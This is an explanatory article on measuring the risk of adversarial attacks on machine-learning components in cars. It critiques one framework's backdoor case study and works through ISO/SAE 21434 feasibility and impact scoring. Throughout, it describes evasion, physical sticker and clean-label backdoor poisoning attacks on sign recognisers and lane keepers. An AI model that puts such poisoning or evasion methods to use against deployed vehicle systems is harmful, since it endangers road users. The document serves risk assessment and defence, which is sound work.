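# Quantifying adversarial attack risk for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

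## What is measured when an attack on a machine-learning component is assessed

The behaviour of a machine-learning component comes from a model fitted to example data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Cars, drones and robots use such components to interpret sensor readings. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill someone. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the model produce errors. Most methods for assessing the risk of such an attack start from two quantities, attacker effort and attack damage. Attacker effort is the time, money, skill, knowledge, access, equipment and computation the attack requires. Attack damage is the harm it causes.

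A traffic-sign recogniser in a modern car takes a camera image and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 80", which is either right or wrong. A lane-keeping controller uses images of the road ahead to estimate where the lane runs and steers the car to stay inside it. The controller works with positions and angles, so someone has to decide how many centimetres of drift count as a failure.

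### Kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues set out a standard vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An evasion attack changes the input of a finished model so that its output is wrong. For example, an attacker might alter a stop sign so that the recogniser returns "speed limit 80". In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself during training. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden flaw, which is activated only by a chosen pattern called the trigger. A lane keeper with a backdoor might hold its lane for years and then drift left when the trigger appears at the roadside. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to the training process and later to put the trigger in front of the camera.

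Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Researchers run white-box tests to see how a system fares against the best-informed attacker, even though few real attackers know that much. Black-box attacks are not necessarily difficult, however. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target. Querying a component inside a car may be harder than querying an online service, because the attacker first needs a way to read the component's output.

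The difference between digital and physical attacks matters just as much for effort. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual formalism in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), with a traffic-sign recogniser as their example. Let *x* be an image, *c* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

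*f(x + δ) ≠ c*.

In a digital attack, *δ* alters the pixel values after the camera has taken the picture, so the attacker needs access to the data stream. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the object itself. The attacker controls only part of the image, so *δ* becomes *M·δ*, where the mask *M* is 1 for the pixels the attacker can change and 0 for all others. The standard example is stickers on a road sign. They have to work at different distances, angles and light levels, but they can be visible if they are inconspicuous enough to pass for graffiti.

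An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as a success, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. An untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds whether the recogniser classifies the sign as "give way" or as "speed limit 80", though the two errors would probably not lead to equally bad accidents.

Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a car approaches an altered stop sign ten times, taking 40 photographs on each approach, and the recogniser misreads the sign in 300 of the 400 images. The success rate per image is 75%. But if nearly all the errors happen at long range, and the recogniser reads the sign correctly from close up on nine of the ten approaches, the success rate per approach may be only 10%. *Achieving the Safety and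 Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, found that measures of success vary so much between papers that nobody can compare the impact of new attacks.

### From the model to the vehicle

A wrong label causes harm only through its effect on the rest of the system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual chain. Sensors deliver data to a perception module, which detects objects and interprets the surroundings. A localisation module locates the vehicle, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module carries it out through the actuators (steering, accelerator and brakes). Some designs replace the whole chain with a single model that maps sensor data directly to control actions. The sign recogniser mostly affects speed (longitudinal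 control), and the lane keeper affects steering (lateral control).

Damage can therefore be measured at two levels. At component level, a tester examines the model alone and counts wrong outputs. At system level, a tester examines the whole vehicle, including its tracking, planning, control and monitors, and counts lane departures, collisions or injuries. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. Under that definition, a misread stop sign becomes a system-level failure when it causes the vehicle to drive through the junction without stopping.

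Errors early in the chain can spread to later stages, which is why *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, treats perception as the most critical stage. But errors can also disappear along the way. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier findings that patches on the road surface made a lane-centering system leave its lane faster than a driver could react, but that attacks causing a model to miss more than 70% of its targets could still leave the full vehicle's behaviour unchanged. So a component-level figure cannot simply be used as a system-level one.

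Most published work nevertheless assesses attacks at component level. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) observes that the founding work on adversarial examples tested single predictions, not behaviour over time. When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for system-level attacks on vehicles, they retrieved 9,748 papers. Filtering by venue left 1,125, and after reading closely and following references they based their taxonomy on 21. Announcements of new attacks often mix the two levels. In September 2026 the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that black-and-white stripes can disrupt the software that estimates the distance to an obstacle. The finding is the disrupted estimate, which might lead to a collision.

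### Why accuracy figures do not measure this risk

A manufacturer will already know how often its sign recogniser errs on ordinary photographs. That number is an average over the images that roads happen to supply:

ordinary error = average over *x* of [1 if *f(x) ≠ c*, otherwise 0].

An opponent does not wait for an unlucky image. Let Δ be the set of changes that the attacker can afford to make. Then the relevant number is

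error under attack = average over *x* of [1 if some *δ* in Δ gives *f(x + δ) ≠ c*, otherwise 0].

A recogniser can have an error rate of 0.1% in ordinary testing and close to 100% under attack, because the inputs that defeat it may be so rare in normal use that no test set contains them. Backdoors are an extreme case. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the model's ordinary performance would suffer and its users would grow suspicious. Accuracy testing does catch one kind of poisoning, which is meant to degrade the model's performance overall.

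The set Δ also makes the definition depend on the attacker's effort. Error under attack can only grow as the attacker's means grow, so the figure means little unless the effort behind it is also stated. A test gives only a lower bound on this error, since an attack may fail because the model is robust or because the tester attacked it poorly. The history of defences suggests that poor testing is a common reason for failed attacks. Vassilev and colleagues summarise work in which one group of researchers got past 13 published defences by designing attacks to suit them.

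Statistics of random failure also don't carry over to deliberate attacks. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and do so independently, both miss it together once in a million. That multiplication no longer applies when an attacker sets out to fool both at once, because the failures are no longer independent. Attacks also concentrate failures within a fleet, since a misleading sign at one junction may affect every car of the same model that passes it.

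### Likelihood, consequence and the records of real attacks

Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences are. Hamon and Junklewitz express this formally as likelihood times impact. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year and would cost €2 million, the risk is €200,000 a year. They add that security analysts often cannot calculate this because they lack meaningful metrics and enough test data, and that machine learning makes the problem worse.

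As of 2026, records of past attacks do not yield a rate for attacks on vehicles that could be used to estimate the likelihood. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, list nine databases with their sizes as of July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,500. Both mix attacks with bias, accidents and other harms that involved no attacker. Most of the nine draw on press reports instead of first-hand accounts, and Bieringer and colleagues know of no established procedure for reporting security incidents that involve AI. They expect this to change once laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting compulsory. Two of the nine cover only security, Huntr with more than 2,300 entries and AIRD with more than 2,000, and both rely on reports from registered users. *When Your AI Becomes a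 Target* (2024) found few real-world reports of AI security incidents and assembled 32 incidents from earlier reports and new ones. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, add that many attacks go unreported.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, describes one on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. But the real-world evasion cases in NIST's taxonomy involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, not driving. *SoK* cites 617 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this figure counts accidents, not attacks.

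Because assessors have no usable figure for how often attacks occur, they measure the effort an attack takes. They reason that a harder attack should be rarer, because fewer people can carry it out and fewer of those who can will bother. A laboratory can measure effort without waiting for a real attack. Reliability engineers count failures per hour of operation, and some security researchers have proposed using effort in place of time. Hamon and Junklewitz assess feasibility by asking whether someone else can reproduce a published attack from its code or description, and whether a malicious person could apply it under real conditions.

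There is a little evidence that real attackers do economise. In a study of a commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers went through 4,600 web pages about which the detector was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind them had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used the optimisation methods that fill the research literature. That is one product in one trade, and phishing is a business, where cheapness pays. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, list motives that include revenge and the sabotage of infrastructure, and attackers who range from hobbyists to state-sponsored groups with nearly unlimited resources. Effort says nothing about motive, so it can stand in for likelihood only as long as motives stay roughly constant from one attack to the next. (In their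 paper "attack cost" means the victim's longer-term losses, which belong under attack damage here.)

### Scales, and three ways to report the result

Whether an assessor may add or multiply measurements depends on their scale. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero. Money and hours are measured on ratio scales, so €200 is twice €100, whether counted in euros or cents. An ordinal scale, such as "low, medium, high", gives only an order. Replacing the words with 1, 2, 3 does not make the step from low to medium equal to the step from medium to high.

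Take two imaginary attacks on the sign recogniser. Attack A is very easy but does little damage, while attack B is middling on both counts. An assessor adds the score for ease to the score for damage and treats the higher total as the greater risk. Any three rising numbers respect the order of the words, yet the totals depend on which ones the assessor picks:

| Numbers for low, medium, high | A (high ease, low damage) | B (medium, medium) | Greater risk |
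|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 1, 4, 5 | 6 | 8 | B |

The attacks are the same in every row, so the sum doesn't show which is worse. Multiplying the scores has the same defect, since the products are 3 and 4 with the numbers in the first row but 5 and 4 with those in the second. Weighting the scores before adding them, as Breier and colleagues do in their framework for organisations, helps only if the steps between scores have a known size.

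Practice divides over what to do with the two quantities once someone has measured them.

- One position is to report effort and damage as separate indicators, as researchers have done for manipulated street signs.
- Another is to grade the ease of the attack and the severity of its impact and to combine the grades into one rating, as the automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 does with a risk value from 1 to 5.
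- The third is to report an expected loss, the sum over all possible outcomes of probability times damage, usually in money per year.

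## Separate indicators for effort and damage

The simplest way to report effort and damage is to publish the measurements side by side and let the reader weigh them. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) proposes a procedure for this, the Risk Measurement Framework, and tries it on a network that recognises German street signs. Schröder and Breier wanted to measure how much damage an attack on a neural network can do and how little effort an attacker needs to do a given amount of damage. They hoped to combine the answers into one risk value, but ended with four values, one for damage and three for effort, and concluded that readers must interpret each individually. Several of the published figures are wrong or hard to interpret, but the argument for keeping the four values separate doesn't depend on those figures.

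### Roots in the 2020 framework

Most of the effort attributes come from the 2020 framework by Breier and colleagues, who classified attacks by four characteristics:

- attacker's knowledge, ranging from white-box to black-box
- attack specificity, or whether the attack is targeted or untargeted
- attack time, or the time and effort the attacker puts into crafting the attack
- attacker's goal, such as disrupting a business process or obtaining a copy of the model

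Breier and colleagues used these characteristics to sort attacks but did not measure them. Their scoring method rates the organisation's own protections. An assessor rates each protection from 0 to 5 on how much it contributes to a property such as confidentiality, and again from 0 to 5 on how relevant it is to a particular asset. The method multiplies the two ratings, then divides each product by the total of the products to give weights that add up to 1. In the worked example, two protections matter for the confidentiality of one asset. Their products are 4 and 20, so their weights are 4/24 = 0.17 and 20/24 = 0.83. If the first protection were fully in place and the second half in place, the asset would score 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

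The older framework combined judgements quite freely. Schröder and Breier kept its four characteristics but dropped the weights and redefined each characteristic as something a test could record. The attacker's goal, originally a description of what the attacker wants, became the number of steps needed to achieve it. Attack time, originally the attacker's work in preparing the attack, became the number of seconds a computer spends training and running the network.

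### The measurement chain in ISO/IEC 27004

For the procedure, Schröder and Breier turned to ISO/IEC 27004 (ISO/IEC, 2016), an international standard with guidance for organisations on measuring their management of information security. An annex describes a chain that leads from a property to a decision, and the companion vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2018) defines most of the links.

| Link | Meaning | Example for a sign recogniser |
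|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property that a person or a machine can distinguish | How well the network labels signs |
| Base measure | An attribute together with a method for quantifying it | The share of test images that get the right label |
| Derived measure | A function of two or more base measures | The sum of several such shares |
| Indicator | The result of combining measures with decision criteria | "Critical", if the sum passes an agreed limit |

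Decision criteria are thresholds, targets or patterns that an organisation uses to decide when to act or investigate further. A measurement becomes an indicator only when it is combined with such criteria. For example, a 6% share of correct labels is only a base measure until somebody decides what share is too low.

The standard's own examples, such as the percentage of laptops with encrypted disks, have little to do with attacks on neural networks. Schröder and Breier describe their framework as following the standard's requirements, but ISO/IEC 27004 contains only guidance. The chain is also optional. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27004*, an independent guide to these standards, the 2016 edition moved most of the first edition's measurement model into the annex.

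Two pieces of the standard's advice are useful for judging the framework, though: valid results should be comparable and reproducible, and an organisation that measures too many attributes may obscure the important ones. The second is a problem for reporting everything separately, because each extra indicator gives the reader more to weigh.

### What the framework records

The framework measures damage with four standard metrics of a classifier's performance. Accuracy is the share of all images that the network labels correctly. Precision and recall are calculated for each class of sign, then averaged over the classes. For stop signs, precision is the share of images labeled "stop" that really show stop signs, and recall is the share of images showing stop signs that the network labels "stop". The F1-score combines precision and recall into one figure.

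To measure effort, the framework records time in seconds and computing resources as processor use and graphics memory. It counts the other three attributes (knowledge, goal and specificity) in steps. Schröder and Breier define a step as a sub-goal the attacker must reach for the attack to succeed, such as choosing a backdoor or training a proxy classifier (a stand-in for the victim's model). They derived the steps from attack code in an open-source library and the research papers behind that code.

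A step count depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. One analyst may count "train a proxy classifier" as one step, while another could count three: obtaining data, choosing an architecture and running the training. Steps also differ in size, since choosing a trigger may take a minute and training a proxy may take hours. Schröder and Breier give some examples of the steps they counted but no full list, so nobody else can check their count. The effort per step also changes once someone has published working code for an attack, because a later attacker can then complete several sub-goals with a single command.

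### The case study

The case study uses a small network that takes colour images of 30 by 30 pixels. It has two layers that detect local patterns, a further layer of 128 units, and 43 outputs, one for each class of sign. Schröder and Breier describe the dataset as 133,000 images with 70 labels, which is more labels than the network can output, so they presumably trained it on part of the dataset. They gave the network no defences because they wanted the greatest possible damage and the least possible effort. They ran all of this on a home computer with an eight-core processor and a gaming graphics card.

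Schröder and Breier chose a clean-label backdoor attack. The attacker alters some training images but keeps their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The network learns to associate a trigger in those images with one class, in this case label 10. Schröder and Breier report poisoning 50% of the training dataset, after which accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. They presumably measured the lower figure on images that contain the trigger.

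The four outputs were:

- an extent of damage of 4.62
- 21 attack steps, of which 10 belong to knowledge, 6 to the goal and 5 to specificity
- an attack time of 1,037.23 seconds, or about 17 minutes
- computing resources of 9% of the processor and 8,137.81 MB of graphics memory

### Checking the damage figure

To calculate the extent of damage, Schröder and Breier subtract each metric from 1, so that a lower accuracy gives a higher damage, and add the results. Anyone can repeat this with the values they publish:

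| Metric | Before attack | After attack | 1 − before | 1 − after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| F1-score | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Sum | | | 0.22 | 3.89 |
| Published figure | | | 0.1 | 4.62 |

Neither published figure matches. Each of the four terms is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed 4 and this method can't produce 4.62. Rounding could shift a sum of four two-decimal figures by at most 0.02, so it doesn't explain the gap. The 4.62 may come from a different run or a different formula. The damage figure therefore fails the standard's reproducibility test, but this doesn't cast doubt on the underlying result, a drop in accuracy from 94% to 6%.

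Even with correct arithmetic, the sum would also seem to count one failure four times. If the network gives label 10 to every image with the trigger, recall is 1 for that class and 0 for the other 42, so the average is 1/43, or about 0.02. That matches the average recall in the case study. The network seems to have assigned label 10 almost every time, which lowered all four metrics together. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered images that get label 10, would be more informative than the sum.

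The metrics also measure effects only on the component, so their values would be the same whether label 10 meant a harmless sign or one that makes a car accelerate.

### Checking the effort figures

The 1,037 seconds include training the network under attack, which the victim does in a typical poisoning attack. Some of the computing is the attacker's, such as training a proxy classifier, but the published figure doesn't separate the two. If a manufacturer trained a network 100 times as large on the same poisoned data, the measured "effort" would rise steeply even though the attacker had done nothing more. The figure also leaves out the hours a person spends reading papers, writing code and obtaining the data, which are probably most of the attacker's effort.

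The memory figure of 8,137.81 MB is doubtful too. Schröder and Breier define computing resources as the minimum hardware an attacker needs, but this figure is more than 99% of the 8,192 MB on their graphics card, an RTX 3060 Ti. They built the network with Keras, which commonly runs on the machine-learning software TensorFlow. TensorFlow's *Use a GPU* explains that the software by default reserves nearly all the graphics memory available to it. If they kept that default, the figure reflects the card's capacity. A network this small would probably have trained on far less memory.

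Schröder and Breier's 50% could mean half of the target class or half of the whole dataset. The library they used has a setting for the share of data to poison. According to its manual, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning*, this share applies only to images of the target class in the clean-label attack. If they entered 50% there, and if the 43 classes were equally large, they altered about 1.2% of the training images. If they altered half of the whole dataset, an attacker would need to control more than 40 times as much data. An attacker might manage to poison the smaller share by contributing pictures to a public collection, while poisoning half of the dataset would probably take an insider.

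None of the four outputs would reflect that difference, because the framework has no attribute for access. Yet access to the training data may well be the hardest part of a real poisoning attack. Reporting indicators separately avoids a misleading total, but it doesn't compensate for a missing indicator.

### Two claims about what cannot be combined

Schröder and Breier keep the figures separate because they know of no consistent metric that covers time in seconds, hardware use in percent and megabytes, and steps in whole numbers. They are right that simply adding the figures would be meaningless, since the total would depend on the units chosen. For the same attack, adding 21 steps to 1,037 seconds gives 1,058, but with the time in minutes the total is about 38.

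From this, Schröder and Breier conclude that readers must consider damage and effort separately. They argue that effort cannot be expressed as a single number and infer that effort cannot be merged with damage. But neither claim follows from the other.

Even if effort could be expressed as a single number in the same unit as damage, it would still be unclear how to combine the two. Suppose every part of an attack could be priced, and the attack would cost €500 and do €2 million of damage. Dividing damage by effort gives €4,000 of damage per euro spent, and subtracting effort from damage gives €1,999,500, but a manufacturer can't tell from either result how likely the attack is.

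An analyst could also combine effort with damage without first totaling the effort. The analyst could use all three effort numbers to estimate the probability that somebody carries out the attack in a given year, then multiply that probability by the damage to get an expected loss. The estimate might be poor for lack of data, but it would not suffer from mismatched units.

A difference in units also doesn't rule out combining measures of effort, since they can be converted to a common unit before being added. Computer rental prices can be used to convert seconds and memory into money, and security certifiers convert time, skill and equipment into attack-potential points. Anyone who rejects such conversions has to show that they distort the result, not just that the original units differ. Schröder and Breier say only that standardising the effort values is impossible "as of now", which leaves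 open the possibility of doing it later.

The framework also applies its own rule inconsistently. It adds counts of 10, 6 and 5 to get 21 steps, which treats a sub-goal in learning about the model as equal to one in carrying out the attack. Nobody has shown that the steps are equal in size, though the shared word "step" makes the addition look harmless. A stricter version would report the three counts and the four damage metrics separately, but it would have about ten numbers instead of four, which is the clutter that ISO/IEC 27004 warns about.

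### A verdict without a threshold

After arguing for four separate values, Schröder and Breier call the risk "critical", the highest of three grades in a classification by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). A minor risk requires no action, because an attack is improbable. A major risk requires countermeasures, and a critical risk requires them as fast as possible. Schröder and Breier justify the grade by saying that the undefended network allowed the highest possible damage for low effort.

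That explanation combines effort and damage, and it depends on what counts as low, for example whether 21 steps are few or many. Schröder and Breier acknowledge that they have no comparable data on the effort of other attacks and that they cannot present the risk "in a plausible way" without such data. They also give no limit in steps, seconds or megabytes above which the grade would change. In the standard's terms, they have base measures and derived measures but lack the decision criteria needed to produce an indicator. The classification doesn't supply these criteria either, because its lowest grade refers to the probability of an attack, which the framework doesn't measure.

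The verdict may still be correct, since an attack that ran on a home computer and made a network mislabel almost every image with a trigger does sound alarming. But it is a judgement by two experts, and another pair with the same four numbers could have said "major". It also shows how hard it is to keep the indicators separate once somebody has to decide what to do, because the experts still combined them, without a written rule.

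### Comparing attacks without a total

Separate indicators can still rank some attacks without conversion. If a second backdoor attack on the same network did more damage in 12 steps and 400 seconds with less memory, it would be worse for the defender on every indicator, so any sensible way of combining the indicators would rank it higher. If it took 5,000 seconds instead, the indicators would conflict, and somebody would have to decide which matters more.

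Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, define this kind of comparison precisely for attacks on the electronic control units of cars. Let *C(P)* be the set of damage scenarios that an attack path *P* can cause, and let *v(P)* be the list of levels it requires for five effort factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment. A path *P′* dominates *P* if

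*C(P′) ⊇ C(P)* and *v(P′) ≤ v(P)* in every factor.

In words, *P′* can do at least as much damage and is no harder in any respect. The comparison uses only the order of the levels, so it works on ordinal scales and doesn't depend on how many points each level gets. For example, an attacker might obtain a secret key by measuring a chip's power consumption, or read it out through a debug port that the manufacturer forgot to close. The open port dominates the power measurement, so spending money on testing the chip against power measurements makes no sense until someone has closed the port. After that, power measurement may become the easiest path left.

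Dominance preserves the sound part of the case for separate reporting, because it doesn't add unlike quantities, and it can still yield a decision. But it gives no answer when one attack needs more time and the other needs better equipment. Breier and Hou don't rely on dominance alone, and they use the automotive standard's summed points for the final rating. One of the two people who proposed separate indicators in 2024 was therefore using a total two years later. This may not be a change of mind, since a method for automotive engineers has to fit the standard they use.

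Schröder and Breier mention running two attacks on the network but publish effort figures for only one. They end by calling for measurements of more attacks, so that analysts could compare effort and damage between them. As of late 2026, no such measurements appear to have followed. HTW Berlin's list of Schröder's publications, *Publikationen von Jan Schröder*, contains only the 2024 paper. Breier and Hou cite the framework in a single sentence, for its conclusion that effort cannot be a single value, and don't apply it to the ten published attacks they examine. *FRAME* (2025), a later risk framework for adversarial attacks, instead evaluates feasibility, impact and success rate and then computes one risk score for each attack.

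## One rating from standard scales of feasibility and impact

Schröder and Breier called their attack "critical" without a written rule for combining four numbers into one grade. The car industry has such a rule in the standard ISO/SAE 21434. In its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers combine a feasibility rating and an impact rating into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

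### Why manufacturers want one number

A car is open to more attacks than its manufacturer can deal with at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, used a system built on large language models to assess 101 threat scenarios for one simplified in-vehicle network. The risk values came out like this:

| Risk value | Number of scenarios |
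|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 33 |

Yang and colleagues consider a scenario worth a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) if its value is 3 or more, which leaves 37 of the 101 scenarios. With separate indicators, the engineers would have had to compare all 101 on several measures, and in many of those comparisons neither scenario would have clearly ranked higher.

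There is also a legal reason. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets the cyber security rules for vehicle approval. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system and a separate approval for each type of vehicle, and it must assess the vehicle's risks to get that approval. The Italian Type Approval Authority's guidelines (2022) treat the two procedures separately and include a model report for each. An auditor who receives a TARA can look up the levels behind a risk value and check whether the company applied its own tables consistently, which takes far less work than repeating the attacks.

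Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains for the UK. They have to identify the risks that suppliers introduce and pass security requirements down to those suppliers, so a manufacturer has good reason to want all its suppliers to use the same scales. If the camera supplier and the brake supplier both use the standard's example tables, the manufacturer can combine their results in one list. If a supplier reported "21 steps and 17 minutes" instead, the manufacturer would have to interpret that result itself.

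This advantage depends on everyone using the same tables, but the standard doesn't require that. Its point values and matrix are examples in annexes, and a company may replace them with its own.

### From asset to treatment

Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, go through the procedure in plain terms. Here it is with a stop sign as the example:

| Step | What the engineers record | Example |
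|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something of value, and the property that needs protecting | The correctness of the sign recogniser's output |
| Damage scenario | The harm to road users if that property fails | The car crosses a junction without stopping and hits another car |
| Threat scenario | How the property could fail | Someone alters a stop sign and the recogniser returns a different label |
| Impact rating | How bad the damage scenario is | Severe |
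| Attack path | The steps that bring the threat about | Prepare a sticker and put it on the sign |
| Feasibility rating | How easy the path is | Medium |
| Risk value | The combination of impact and feasibility | 4 |
| Treatment | What the company does about it | Add a check against map data |

The engineers rate impact from the damage scenario alone. Breier and Hou warn against raising the impact rating for a clever technique, because a sophisticated laboratory attack on something unimportant still has low impact. The engineers rate feasibility for each attack path. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the rating of the easiest one, so finding a harder path doesn't change the threat's feasibility rating.

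A company can treat the risk in four ways: avoid it by dropping the function, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. If the company shares the risk, or retains it because of some assumption, it records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim" that it can keep monitoring.

### Five factors for feasibility

The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open and gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for attack potential, a method adapted from ISO/IEC 18045, which evaluators use when they certify the security of IT products. It has five factors:

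- Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- Specialist expertise is the skill the attacker needs.
- Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs.
- Window of opportunity describes the access the attacker needs and how hard it is to get.
- Equipment ranges from things anyone can buy to devices made for the purpose.

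| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
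| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

More points mean a harder attack, so a higher total gives a lower feasibility rating. A total of 0 to 13 is rated high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The feasibility ratings cover unequal parts of the scale. The largest possible total is 57, and "very low" covers more than half of the scale, while "low" covers only five points. Time counts for more than any other factor. An attack that takes over a month gets at least 17 points for time alone, which rules out a high feasibility rating. No other factor can rule out that rating by itself, because none contributes more than 11 points.

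### Impact and the risk value

Engineers rate impact on road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A crash is a safety impact, a car that won't start is an operational impact, and a stolen record of someone's journeys is a privacy impact. Engineers rate each category as negligible, moderate, major or severe.

The four ratings still have to be combined into one. Breier and Hou use the highest rating among a threat's damage scenarios. This avoids having to decide how much financial loss is as bad as a broken leg, but it gives an attack with one severe consequence the same rating as an attack with four.

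A matrix then gives the risk value. The standard's example, as Unger and colleagues reproduce it, is:

| Impact | High feasibility | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A formula can do nearly the same job:

*R = 1 + I·F*

Here *I* and *F* are the numerical values of the impact and feasibility levels. Suppose the four levels on each scale have the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. A severe impact with high feasibility then gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and a major impact with medium feasibility gives 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25, which rounds down to 3. After rounding down, the formula agrees with the matrix in 15 of the 16 cells. The exception is a severe impact with very low feasibility, which the matrix rates 2. The formula gives 1 because *F* is 0, the same rating as for an attack that does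 no damage.

The values are a convention, as numbers on an ordinal scale always are. With evenly spaced values (0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2), a severe impact with medium feasibility would give 3.67, or 3 after rounding down, whereas the matrix gives 4. A matrix avoids this problem because someone chose each cell directly, though they may not have chosen well.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The following ratings are illustrative. They don't come from a measured attack, and another team could defend different ones.

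| Factor | Level | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month | The sticker has to work from different distances and in different light | 4 |
| Specialist expertise | expert | The attacker has to understand how image classifiers fail | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | restricted | Some details of the recogniser are known only to the manufacturer's partners | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | easy | The sign stands beside a public road | 1 |
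| Equipment | standard | A home computer and a printer are enough | 0 |
| Total | | | 14 |

A total of 14 means medium feasibility. A car that fails to stop at a stop sign could kill someone, so the impact is severe, and the matrix gives a risk value of 4. This rating assumes that neither a driver nor any other part of the car prevents the accident.

Now change one rating at a time and leave the others as they were:

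| Change | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Knowledge is public | 11 | High | 5 |
| Window is unlimited | 13 | High | 5 |
| Window is moderate | 17 | Medium | 4 |
| Window is difficult | 23 | Low | 3 |
| Time is up to 6 months | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Impact is major | 14 | Medium | 3 |

Some of these changes are reasonable responses to new information. If an attacker can develop the sticker on a substitute model, the restricted details no longer matter and the risk should go up. Other changes are harder to justify. An attack that takes 30 days has a risk value of 4, and one that takes 32 days has a value of 2. The value can also be 4 or 5 depending on whether an assessor rates access to a roadside sign as "easy" or "unlimited", a seemingly small distinction that depends on whether it matters that somebody might be watching.

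### Two simpler methods and physical attacks

The standard's other two examples need fewer judgements. One is based only on where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for a local attack, and very low for one that needs physical access.

The remaining method borrows the exploitability formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade flaws in IT products:

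*E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U*

In the formula *E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*, *V* is the attacker's position, *C* is the complexity of the attack, *P* is the privileges it requires, and *U* is whether a user has to take some action. For physical attacks, *V* is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* can't exceed about 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating.

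Breier and Hou point out that both methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, however easy it is, so its risk value is at most 2. In their experience, companies commonly act on values of 3 and above, so such a company would never act on a physical attack if it used either method. Their ten published attacks on car components all needed physical access and all succeeded, but both methods would rate every one very low.

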